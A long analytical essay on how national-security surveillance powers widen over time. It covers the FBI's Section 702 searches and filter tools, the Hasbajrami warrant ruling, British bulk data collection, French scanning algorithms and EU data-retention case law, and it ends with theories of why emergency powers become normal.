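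Many searches broke even these rules. A FISA Court opinion from April 2022, which the government released a year later, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches in 2020 and early 2021. The agents lacked the required specific facts suggesting that a search would find foreign intelligence or, under the rules at the time, evidence of a crime. *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, lists searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The agent who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient foreign ties. The FBI has also admitted to improper searches for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at the 2020 racial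 justice protests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

In 2018 Congress began requiring a court order before agents could read the results of some searches for ordinary crimes. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, except to address threats to life or serious injury or to meet legal duties such as giving defendants evidence that might help them. The FBI ran 1,081 searches to meet such legal duties in the year to November 2025, up from 113 the year before, and none for threats to life. It also reported that from 2023 to 2025 it did not open any non-national-security criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data.

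Those figures suggest that ordinary policing now plays a small part in the FBI's use of the data. But the ban does not cover mixed-purpose searches, such as those in a terrorism case that is also a criminal case, and the NSA can still pass on evidence of unrelated crimes that its analysts come across.

### Messages that only mentioned a target

For several years the NSA also collected messages that were neither to nor from a target but contained a target's email address in the text, which intelligence officials called "about" collection. It found these messages by scanning internet traffic on major networks. If two people in Ohio emailed each other and one pasted in the Istanbul engineer's address, the system could capture the message. Supporters said this could reveal unknown associates of a target, but it also gave the NSA messages from people who had never contacted a target.

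In 2011 the FISA Court found that the NSA's collection from internet networks took in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The court allowed the collection to continue under stricter rules, including a ban on searching that data for Americans. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had often broken the ban. The court delayed its yearly approval, and in April 2017 the NSA ended "about" collection rather than try to fix it.

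In January 2018 Congress allowed the NSA to resume collecting messages that refer to a target but are not to or from one, provided the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved and Congress had advance notice. The 2024 law removed that option, and the statute now forbids agencies to collect such messages intentionally. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) lists this ban among the programme's basic limits. This expansion was reversed because the court had put a condition on the data that analysts could not reliably meet, which made the practice harder to keep than to abandon.

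### Which companies have to help

The 2008 law applied to phone companies, internet and email providers, cloud storage services, and other "communication service" providers with access to people's messages. In 2022 a company that had received an order objected that it did not fit this definition. The FISA Court agreed, and its appeals court upheld the decision in 2023, saying that Congress could change the definition. The published rulings hid the type of company, but The New York Times later reported that the case concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

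In the 2024 law, Congress extended the definition to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Critics pointed out that many ordinary businesses, including office landlords, repair firms and cleaning contractors, have access to such equipment. The Justice Department promised senators in a letter to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition later that year, but Congress did not do so in 2024.

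Unlike in the phone records case, the FISA Court had refused to stretch the old wording, so the government had to ask Congress to change it. Lawmakers could not name the type of company in a public law because it was secret, so they chose words that covered far more than they apparently intended. The main limit now is the Justice Department's promise, which a later administration could withdraw.

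### What the search numbers count

The government's strongest evidence of restraint is that FBI searches for Americans fell 94% between 2022 and 2025, according to its fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Twelve months to November | FBI search terms linked to Americans | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 2.9 million | About 1.9 million came from a check for possible victims of foreign hackers |
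| 2022 | 119,383 | Agents now had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI introduced new penalties for improper searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | The new law took effect on 20 April; leaves out searches made with a filter tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Press reports suggest that other filter searches are missing |

These figures count distinct search terms, not people or individual searches. If ten agents search for the same email address, the FBI counts one term, but if one agent looks up a person by name, passport number and three email addresses, it counts five. The FBI can also run many searches at once in a batch job. If one of 50 terms in a batch belongs to an American, all 50 count as searches for Americans.

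The FBI also revised its counting method for the 2022 figures, which let it remove duplicates from its totals for the first time. The old method gave 204,090 searches for that year and the new one gave 119,383, so comparing an old total with a new one would show a drop that did not happen.

Other agencies' figures are not directly comparable with the FBI's. The NSA counts every search of metadata alone, but for message content it counts the terms it has approved for searching, even if nobody uses them. Dividing 278,000 improper searches by 2.9 million terms also does not give an error rate for 2021, because the two figures cover different periods and count different things.

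The totals also depend on agents labelling their searches correctly. In its report for one quarter of 2024, the government recorded 2,275 FBI searches for Americans. It found 56 searches wrongly marked as not involving an American and 261 wrongly marked as involving one, though 113 of the 261 were deliberate tests of the system.

The total fell by about 98% between 2021 and 2023, before the 2024 law, partly because the 2021 figure included the enormous hacking check and partly because the FBI had changed its software and rules. Agents had previously searched Section 702 data by default, sometimes without realising it. The 2024 law made many of the FBI's new rules legal requirements, and the total fell by another 90% in the year the law took effect. It then rose by about a third in 2025.

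### When is a filter a search?

Under the 2024 law, an FBI agent who wants to search for an American's messages needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer and must record the reason. The Justice Department then audits the search. These safeguards apply to a "query", so an agency can avoid them by finding the same messages with a method that does not count as one.

The FBI had a tool, an "advanced filter function", that seemed to do this. An agent could choose a case file or a target's account and see the messages collected from it. The agent could then open a list of the people who had been in contact with the target, pick one, and read that person's messages. For the Istanbul engineer, the list would include the cousin in Ohio. Clicking on the cousin would show much the same emails as searching for the cousin's address within the engineer's account, but the agent would not have to give a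 reason or ask for approval.

After examining how the software worked, Justice Department lawyers found in February 2025 that choosing a person from the list ran a new query on the raw data, using that person's account as the search term. They rejected the argument that this was not a new search. That argument was reasonable, since the agent could already read the engineer's messages, including those from the cousin, and a filter could be seen as only arranging them more conveniently. The FBI turned the tool off at the lawyers' direction and promised to notify the FISA Court before using it again.

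According to the Brennan Center, the department had learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after the new law passed. The filter searches had not been recorded or audited as the law required, so nobody can say how many there were. The department told the court that it lacked the historical data to judge whether they had been proper. If agents used the tool often, the fall in official searches in 2024 would partly reflect agents using the filter instead.

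The argument resembles the NSA's claim in 2009 that the court's limits on phone records did not apply until the records were "archived". In both cases, officials kept a rule's wording but defined one of its terms so that the rule did not apply to what their software was doing. Such a change can be hard for outsiders to spot because it may look like an ordinary software feature.

The court was also examining an NSA system that let analysts search Section 702 data for accounts the agency was monitoring under Executive Order 12333. That order governs much surveillance abroad and defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government said its internal policies made the two definitions match in practice. In March 2025 the judge found that the evidence did not fully support this and demanded more information.

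### The ruling of 17 March 2026

A year later the court ruled on filters again. The government has not published the ruling, and the privacy group EPIC sued for a copy in November 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the judge had renewed the programme for another year (*Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*). One of them said the judge had also raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, NSA and other agencies. According to unclassified government talking points that the outlet obtained, the court found that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and the government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem.

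The New York Times reported that, in the judge's view, a search on a foreign target becomes a search for an American once an analyst narrows the results to that American's messages. Agencies would therefore have to redesign their filters. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm this report. *Senators* (2026), an article on the website VPNLab.io, summarises a similar account that WIRED published in October, which said the filters had let analysts find Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires.

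The Brennan Center concludes from the press coverage that the FBI had begun using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's agreement, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. If so, the practice continued after the first tool was shut down. The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, but the outcome is unclear. Until the government releases the ruling, outsiders cannot tell how many searches were involved, whether agencies had told the court about the tools, or how the judge defined a query.

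### The case for searching without a warrant

The government argues that a search does not collect anything new. Section 702 lets the agencies obtain these messages lawfully, and police officers do not normally need a warrant to look through their own files. ODNI adds that searches can protect Americans. The FBI estimated that, of the 7,413 search terms it used in 2025, 786 were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, such as a possible victim of hacking, and 3,934 related to targets or subjects of its investigations.

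Officials also say a warrant would often be impossible to get. A judge would require probable cause, but analysts often search for a name as their first step in checking whether a threat is real. In 2025, 28% of the FBI's searches for Americans returned any data, down from 38% in 2024. Critics could take this as a sign that many searches rest on weak suspicions. ODNI argues that an empty result is useful too, because it can clear someone whose name and travel resemble a suspect's.

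The FBI's compliance has improved, at least for the searches it records. In the reviews the FISA Court described in March 2025, 0.9% of 19,364 FBI searches failed to meet the legal standard, compared with 4.2% in the reviews described a year earlier. The government now says it reviews every recorded search for an American and finds 98.9% of them compliant. The main weakness in this evidence is that reviewers could not check the filter searches, which nobody had recorded.

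Most judges who have considered the issue have sided with the government. The FISA Court has repeatedly approved the programme. It judges the searches as part of the whole system, including its rules on targeting, storage and use, and does not ask whether each search would need a warrant by itself. Lawmakers are more evenly divided, and in 2024 a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212.

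### The Hasbajrami ruling

One federal judge has disagreed with the FISA Court. In September 2011 police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 15 years. The government revealed only after he had gone to prison that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the long dispute that followed.

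A judge let Hasbajrami withdraw his guilty plea but refused to exclude the evidence. Hasbajrami then pleaded guilty again on condition that he could appeal. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, agreed with the government that agencies may collect an American's emails without a warrant if the agencies are lawfully monitoring the foreigner at the other end. But it treated a later search for the American as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which had to be reasonable in its own right. It compared this to the rule that police who seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it. It also worried that a huge store of messages, open to searches about anyone, would work like a general warrant. The court did not know enough about the searches in Hasbajrami's case to rule on them, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

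In a ruling made public in January 2025, the lower court decided that the FBI had needed a warrant. The government relied on an exception to the warrant rule for foreign intelligence, which applies if the purpose goes beyond ordinary policing and a warrant would probably hinder the work. The judge accepted that the purpose went beyond ordinary policing, but not that a warrant would probably have hindered the work. The FBI had run searches about Hasbajrami over many months, and the government had not explained why it lacked time to get one.

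The decision was the first by any federal court to require a warrant for searches of Section 702 data, but Hasbajrami stayed in prison. The judge allowed the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved rules in 2011 and could not have known that they needed a warrant.

The ruling may have limited effect even if it stands. Critics noted that it accepts national security as a valid reason for such searches, so the government could avoid a warrant in future cases by showing that it had to act quickly. The ruling also applies to searches the FBI ran before the 2024 reforms.

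The Second Circuit is reviewing the government's position in a second appeal. It heard arguments on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026) and does not appear to have ruled yet. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection can continue until March 2027 under the certification the FISA Court approved in March. A decision for Hasbajrami would not bind the FISA Court, which could keep approving warrantless searches. But federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could then exclude evidence the FBI found through them.

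## Have security exceptions widened in Britain, France and the European Union?

Security exceptions have widened in Britain and France. British ministers used a vague power in a telecoms law to collect records of people's communications in bulk, and kept this secret for more than a decade. France began scanning communications networks for signs of terrorism as an experiment, made the scanning permanent, and then extended it to other threats. The European Union's highest court has refused to let governments escape EU privacy law simply by invoking national security, but it allows more data retention now than it did in 2016.

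### Britain's secret directions

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister, without a judge's approval, give telecoms companies directions in the interests of national security or relations with a foreign government. It did not mention communications data. Ministers had to show each direction to Parliament unless they thought disclosure would do harm, and they could forbid the company to reveal it.

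Ministers used this power to make companies hand over metadata in bulk. The metadata went to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from 2001 and to MI5, the domestic security service, from 2005, according to the case summary *Tribunal finds that legislative regime for collection of bulk communications data*. Privacy International, the campaign group that later challenged the practice in court, says it began in March 1998.

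The government admitted the collection in November 2015, when it published a draft law to replace the old power. It had already acknowledged in March that the agencies held "bulk personal datasets". These are large files, such as a passport register, that mostly list people of no interest to the agencies.

Privacy International challenged both practices before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. In *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the tribunal held that both were lawful under British law. It also found that both had breached the European Convention on Human Rights until the government admitted them, because the Convention requires that people be able to find out, in outline, what rules allow the state to intrude on their privacy.

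The Tribunal objected to the secrecy and the weak safeguards but accepted the broad reading of Section 94. In the American phone records case, by contrast, the appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant". The British government could remedy much of the breach by admitting what it was doing and publishing rules. In a further judgment, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2018) found that foreign secretaries had unlawfully left GCHQ to choose which data to demand from companies.

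The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced Section 94. Agencies can still collect communications data in bulk, but a minister must issue a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The earlier process had never involved a judge. Parliament also gave a secret practice a public legal basis, as Congress had done with Section 702 in 2008.

### Lighter rules for "low or no" privacy

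The 2016 Act applied the same rules to every bulk personal dataset. An agency that wanted to keep an online encyclopedia with entries on living people needed the same kind of warrant as one that wanted passport records. In 2023 the Home Secretary asked David Anderson, a lawyer, to review the law. He recorded the agencies' complaint that the process was too burdensome and slowed work such as training machine-learning models, for which companies and universities could use the same public data freely. Anderson recommended a lighter procedure, and Parliament adopted one in April 2024.

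Under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the head of an intelligence agency, rather than a minister, authorises datasets in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Officials must consider all the circumstances when judging this, including whether people made the data public themselves. A Judicial Commissioner must still approve the decision, but can approve a whole category of datasets at once. The agency can then add new datasets of that kind without going back to the Commissioner. The Act also doubled the length of ordinary dataset warrants, from six months to twelve.

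The government's explanatory notes to the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* argue that the old safeguards went beyond what the Convention requires for such data. That is hard to dispute for an encyclopedia or a collection of news articles, but less clear for personal material. Someone who posts family photographs on a public page may not mind strangers seeing them but still not expect an intelligence agency to train face-recognition software on them. The Act leaves the agency to make the first judgement about what that person could reasonably expect. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* criticises the draft guidance for leaving the rules ambiguous and open to arbitrary use.

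Most of the 2024 change is what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback, because the agencies could already hold these datasets with a warrant. If approval was the main thing stopping them from gathering public data on a large scale, removing a minister from the process and allowing approval by category could still lead them to hold far more of it. Parliament debated the change in public, so it is not function creep in Koops's sense.

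### France's scanning algorithms

France's intelligence law of 24 July 2015 allowed automated scanning of metadata on telecoms networks to detect terrorist threats. *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Jourda, 2026), a report for the French Senate, describes the procedure. An intelligence service proposes a program that searches for a set pattern of behaviour. The prime minister authorises it after receiving an opinion from the CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees surveillance. A unit under the prime minister runs the program, so the intelligence service does not see the data being scanned.

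If the program flags a connection, the service needs a second authorisation to learn whose it is. It then has sixty days to use the data before it must be deleted. The unit immediately destroys data that the program does not flag.

Parliament adopted the technique as an experiment due to end in December 2018. It extended the deadline to 2020, then to 2021, and then made the scanning permanent. Since then it has repeatedly changed what the programs may look for and which data they may read.

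| Date | Purposes | Data | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Terrorism | Metadata | December 2018, later moved to 2020 and 2021 |
| July 2021 | Terrorism | Full web addresses added | None |
| July 2024 | National defence and foreign interference added | Unchanged | 1 July 2028 for the new purposes |
| June 2025 | Constitutional Council blocks the addition of organised crime | Council removes full web addresses | Unchanged |
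| August 2026 | Organised crime added | Full web addresses restored, with conditions | 1 July 2029 for all purposes except terrorism |

Web addresses often reveal content. The address of a search results page usually contains the search terms, and the address of a news article often contains its headline. The intelligence services wanted web addresses because most communication has moved from telephone networks to the internet, where older kinds of metadata are less useful. Web addresses could also help to detect cyberattacks.

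### What the Constitutional Council struck down

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, approved the original technique in July 2015. When it reviewed the 2021 law, it ruled on other provisions and did not examine the use of web addresses. In 2025, Parliament extended the scanning to organised crime in a law on drug trafficking. This allowed the Council to examine the use of web addresses, because it can review an older law when a new one amends it.

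On 12 June 2025 France's Constitutional Council struck down the extension of the programs to organised crime, and their use of web addresses for any purpose. It found that the programs could systematically analyse data on a large scale, that this data might reveal the content of messages or of the pages people read, and that Parliament had not specified which addresses the programs could use. The official commentary on the decision explained that Parliament had to set these limits itself rather than leave them to the CNCTR, and that the Council had not meant to ban the technique permanently.

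The government treated the decision as a guide to drafting a new law. Article 32 of the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) restored both powers fourteen months later. A program can now use a full web address only if it meets one of three conditions:

- it leads to material related to the threat, such as a terrorist group's website;
- there are serious reasons to believe that people use the material it leads to for the threat;
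- it has technical features that could reveal the threat, such as the signature of a known cyberattack.

The second condition is the broadest. Jourda gives the example of search queries containing revealing keywords, which means a program could flag people for what they look up. Parliament considered separating the technical part of a web address from the part that reveals content, but the intelligence services said this was impossible and that adversaries would exploit the gap.

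The new law also strengthens oversight. The CNCTR now has thirty days to give its opinion on a new program, or forty-five if the program uses web addresses, up from 72 hours. If it misses the deadline, the program cannot start until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled. Previously, the prime minister could start it anyway. The CNCTR can also inspect both the data that the programs scan and the results. It had already been taking longer than 72 hours and helping to design the programs, so some of these changes only made existing practice compulsory.

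Under the sunset clause (an automatic end date), the permitted purposes are due to shrink back to terrorism in July 2029, but the programs will still be allowed to use web addresses. The law also requires the government to report to Parliament on the 2024 purposes before 1 July 2026. That deadline was carried over from the earlier law and had already passed when the president signed the new one.

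### Few programs, wide powers

French intelligence services have put only eight algorithms into operation since 2017, and six were still running in 2026. Each takes about eighteen months to design. The CNCTR argues that the technique is not mass surveillance, because the services cannot see what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. But the algorithms read the data of everyone whose traffic passes through the chosen networks, most of whom are under no suspicion.

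Jourda reports that the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), Parliament's intelligence committee, examined the programs and found the technique useful but its results uneven. Some algorithms had not worked as hoped, and the committee thought it too early for firm conclusions. Parliament nevertheless added organised crime to the permitted uses three months later. Legal powers have therefore grown much faster than the use of the technique or the evidence that it works.

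### The Olympic video experiment

France also called its algorithmic video surveillance an experiment. A law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let police use software to analyse images from security cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software looks for particular things, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts an operator. The law barred facial recognition. The Constitutional Council approved the experiment with binding conditions in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023).

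The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. *Contribution extérieure sur la loi* (Levain, 2025), a submission from the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, cites that decision. The permission therefore lapsed and had not returned by December 2025, when members of the National Assembly were debating a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics that would revive it.

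Opponents on the left and the right tried to stop or narrow the revival. Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) proposed deleting it in *Amendement N° CL7*. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues proposed allowing the software only during the Games, from 1 to 17 February 2030, in *Amendement N° CL44*. Both amendments failed, and the experiment's end date became 31 December 2027.

Within months the government sought to prolong the experiment and widen its scope through an article in a security bill known as RIPOST. The National Assembly's law committee deleted the article on 18 June 2026 by adopting *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026). The government then asked the full Assembly to restore it with an end date of 31 December 2030. Parliament passed the bill in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (La Quadrature du Net,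 2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the measures adopted.

The evidence was limited here too. A Sénat evaluation found it insufficient to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards prolonging the trial. Extending one inconclusive trial is reasonable, but if weak results always lead to an extension, an experiment can continue indefinitely without anyone showing that it works. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, who wanted to keep the 2027 date, argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the system to be effective.

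The video experiment has so far expanded mainly by lasting longer. It is a policing power with some national security uses, not strictly a national security exception. Its history resembles that of the scanning algorithms, which also began with a fixed end date that Parliament moved more than once.

### Can a government opt out of EU law?

Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state. If this exempts everything a government does for national security from EU law, the EU Court of Justice cannot enforce privacy rights in that area. The Court has decided how far the exemption reaches mostly in cases about data retention, where governments make telecoms companies keep records of their customers' communications.

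An EU directive of 2006 required companies to keep everyone's phone and internet metadata for between six months and two years. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in the *Digital Rights Ireland* case, because it interfered with the privacy of almost the whole population without adequate limits. Many countries kept their own retention laws. On 21 December 2016, in the *Tele2* and *Watson* cases, the Court ruled that national laws could not impose blanket retention either, as EU Law Analysis (2017) recounts. Governments could require retention to fight serious crime only if they targeted the retention, for instance at particular people or places.

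Those cases concerned crime. Several governments argued that national security was different, and in 2017 the British Tribunal provisionally agreed that the Section 94 directions fell outside EU law. It referred the question to the EU Court, which answered on 6 October 2020 in *Privacy International*. The Court decided *La Quadrature du Net*, a case mainly about French law, on the same day.

The Court held that a government does not escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. EU law regulates how telecoms companies handle customers' data, including when they store it or hand it over on a government's orders. Only what the state does itself, without placing duties on companies, falls outside these rules, so an agency that taps a cable with its own equipment could still avoid them.

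Under this reading, much of what had been excluded from the law's scope was instead permitted only on certain conditions. In *Privacy International* the Court ruled that governments could not require companies to send everyone's data to the intelligence agencies. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal applied that ruling in *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021) and declared the Section 94 regime incompatible with EU law. By then Britain had left the EU and replaced Section 94, so the Tribunal's ruling came too late to change much.

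### What the Court allowed in 2020

In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court also relaxed its position, accepting that a government facing a serious threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's metadata. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government can renew it.

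The Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes protection against activities capable of "seriously destabilising the fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures of ...", such as terrorism. The definition matters because the kinds of data retention the Court allows depend on the aim.

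| Aim | Records of everyone's calls, messages and locations | Everyone's IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Allowed since 2020, during a serious threat | Allowed since 2020 |
| Serious crime | Not allowed; targeted retention only | Allowed since 2020, for a limited period |
| Any crime | Not allowed | Allowed since 2024, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data |

The national security exception became nearly permanent in France. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État accepted that the terrorist threat justified general retention of communications data, provided that the government regularly reassessed the threat. The prime minister issued a one-year order that October and renewed it in later years. Some terrorist threat is always foreseeable, so a government can probably meet the EU Court of Justice's test every year.

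The Conseil d'État also let investigators of serious crime use the data kept for national security. This would have undone the Court's distinction, because police could have used data that the government was not allowed to retain for them. In April 2022, in an Irish murder case, the Court ruled that authorities could not use data retained for national security to investigate serious crime. It also rejected the European Commission's argument that especially serious crime could count as a threat to national security.

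### From terrorism to copyright

The Court relaxed its rules again on 30 April 2024, in a case about a French agency that warns people whose internet connections are used to share films or music illegally. Copyright holders give the agency the IP addresses involved, and internet companies tell it which customers were using them. In 2020 the Court had allowed general retention of IP addresses only for national security and serious crime, which do not include illegally sharing a film.

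The full Court held that keeping IP addresses is not necessarily a serious intrusion. Governments can require companies to keep them to fight any crime, if the companies store them separately from other data so that nobody can combine them to build a picture of a person's life. Officials may use the addresses only to identify a suspect, and in some cases of repeated infringement they need approval from a court or independent body before going further.

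The Court reasoned that for some online offences an IP address may be the only way to find the culprit, and that without it the law would be almost impossible to enforce. That is a strong argument, but it applies to nearly every offence committed online. The Court's reasoning also depends on companies keeping the data separate, which customers cannot check.

This expanded police powers, but the Court did not widen its definition of national security to cover it. The Court has consistently refused to let governments keep everyone's call and location records to fight crime, and it has kept governments' orders to companies subject to EU law. The 2020 ruling limits automated analysis of metadata, such as that done by the French algorithms, to serious threats to national security. France's 2026 extension of those algorithms to drug and arms trafficking is hard to reconcile with that limit, since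 the Court treats such offences as serious crime rather than threats to national security.

### Scoring the three cases

The European column measures change since the Court's 2016 ruling.

| Measure | British bulk data | French scanning algorithms | EU Court on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Little change: mainly national security | Yes: from terrorism to defence, foreign interference and organised crime | Yes: blanket retention for national security, then of IP addresses for any crime |
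| People covered | Yes: from companies receiving directions to their customers in general | Little change: the programs always scanned people under no suspicion | Yes: from targeted groups to everyone |
| Data | Yes: metadata in bulk, under a law that did not mention it | Yes: full web addresses | Partly: all metadata for national security, but only IP addresses for ordinary crime |
| Tools | Yes: easier use of public data to train software | Little change: the same technique with new criteria | Yes: automated analysis, under conditions |
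| Agencies with access | Yes: GCHQ, then MI5 | No: the same six intelligence services | Yes: includes a copyright agency |
| Duration | Yes: secret directions for over a decade, and longer dataset warrants since 2024 | Yes: from a three-year experiment to a permanent power | Partly: temporary orders that governments can renew |

As these powers widened, safeguards were strengthened in some cases and loosened in others. Britain added oversight by judges in 2016 and loosened the rules for some datasets in 2024. France gave its oversight commission more time and access in the same law that widened the scanning, largely because the Constitutional Council had demanded clearer limits. The Council's objection led to a more detailed law that kept most of the disputed power. Britain's 2016 Act also kept the disputed power under more detailed rules, but the government had published the draft almost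 a year before the Tribunal ruled, so the ruling did not prompt the draft. The EU Court's 2022 ruling went further by closing off a use of the data that a national court had already approved.

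## Why do exceptions expand, and do they always?

Security exceptions do not always expand, but officials can widen them quietly, while narrowing them usually takes a public fight. Six mechanisms account for most of the growth in the American, British and French cases. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the best-known theory of why such growth lasts, and several powers have shrunk. Nobody knows what share of exceptions expand, because many cases never become public.

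### Six mechanisms of growth

Expansion often starts when an agency wants to do something the law does not clearly allow and its own lawyer finds a reading that allows it. The people who would object never hear about it. More than two years passed before new Justice Department lawyers forced changes to the programme that Yoo's opinion on FISA had supported. A court may not prevent this if it hears only one side. In May 2006 a FISA Court judge approved the collection of nearly all call records one day after the date on the government's memorandum. But when a company objected to a Section 702 order in 2022, the same court ruled against the government.

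Exceptions can also expand without a vote in the legislature, because the same words can cover more as technology changes. A demand for every "relevant" record could hardly have meant the records of a whole country's phone calls before computers could store and search them. Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 did not mention communications data, but ministers later used it to collect such data in bulk.

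An agency can reuse data it already holds more easily than it can collect new data. Collection may require equipment, a company's help and a judge's approval, while a new kind of search may require only a change in internal rules. The NSA first stored Americans' emails as a by-product of watching foreigners, and in 2011 the FISA Court let NSA analysts search those emails for particular Americans.

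When a secret practice becomes public, lawmakers often write it into law. By then they have to decide whether to shut down a working programme that officials call essential, rather than whether to approve a new one. Passing a statute also lets them answer the complaint that the programme lacked a legal basis. Congress did this with much of the warrantless wiretapping in 2008, and the British Parliament did it with bulk communications data in 2016.

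Politicians also have more to fear from an attack than from excessive surveillance, whose victims may never learn of it. Givens (2013), in *The NSA Surveillance Controversy*, describes a legislator's nightmare of repealing an anti-terrorism law a week before an attack. Voters would blame the legislator even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack. Four American cities passed resolutions against the Patriot Act, and members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to cut it back, but administrations of both parties renewed its expiring provisions. The motive is hard to prove because officials rarely admit to it. In 2019, Director Coats asked to keep a phone records power that the NSA had stopped using, which could reflect fear of blame or ordinary caution. Givens also points out that a law may survive because it works.

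Finally, emergency rules can become the normal starting point for the next set of rules. This is the mechanism scholars have argued about most.

### How emergency rules become normal

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argues that governments and citizens wrongly believe they can keep emergency powers separate from ordinary law. They expect the powers to apply only for a time, in one place or to one group. Gross calls this the "assumption of separation" and thinks it makes people more willing to accept harsh measures.

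His clearest example is the right to silence in Britain. In 1988 the government restricted it in Northern Ireland by letting courts hold a suspect's silence against them. Ministers said terrorists were abusing the right, but the order applied to every criminal suspect there. In 1994 Parliament copied the provisions almost word for word into a law for England and Wales. Opponents were more vocal this time, but many of them had not objected to the Northern Ireland order, and the public had heard the arguments for more than five years.

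In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued sweeping emergency regulations, which Jewish lawyers there condemned as a danger to life and freedom. Israel kept them after independence. Menachem Begin, as opposition leader in 1951, called them "Nazi" and "tyrannical". His own government later reformed the detention rules but defended special measures as necessary. Almost all the other regulations were still in force when Gross wrote.

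Gross compares this process to a patient's need for rising doses of a drug. Officials facing a new crisis start from the powers they had in the last one, and the new, harsher measures make the old ones look moderate. Officials also get used to the convenience of emergency powers. Israeli ministers could issue emergency regulations under a 1948 ordinance but rarely did so until the 1973 war. From 1974 they used them almost routinely, including to order strikers back to work.

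In a footnote, Gross summarises a five-step pattern that the legal scholar Walsh found in Ireland:

1. The legislature passes an emergency law against terrorism.
2. The police stretch its powers in terrorism cases.
3. The public, lawyers and judges accept the wider use.
4. The police use the powers against ordinary criminals.
5. The legislature writes the practice into ordinary criminal law.

American surveillance after 2001 followed a similar path until Congress put the practice into law, except that much of the stretching and the judicial approval happened in secret.

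These examples show that temporary rules can spread, but not that the emergency caused the spread. British politicians had complained since the early 1970s that professional criminals were abusing the right to silence, so the restrictions might have reached England without the conflict in Northern Ireland. The conflict may have given supporters an opportunity to pass the restrictions more than a reason to want them. Gross also chose cases in which powers lasted, so the selection cannot show how often powers lapse.

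### The case against a ratchet

According to the ratchet theory, named after a device that turns in only one direction, each emergency increases the government's power, and that power never falls all the way back afterwards. The law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) gave a stark version, warning that four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 over half a century would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

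In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Posner and Vermeule argue that this theory lacks a mechanism. Its supporters need to explain both what lets powers rise and what stops them from falling. If voters and legislators can grant a power in a crisis, they can presumably withdraw it later. The theory also implies that people accept new powers without foreseeing that those powers will outlast the crisis, which Posner and Vermeule find implausible. They attribute the long rise of executive power to changes in technology and population, and note that individual rights have grown over the same period. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), quoted by Givens, they add that even if a ratchet exists, "it is not clear that the resulting ratchet process is bad".

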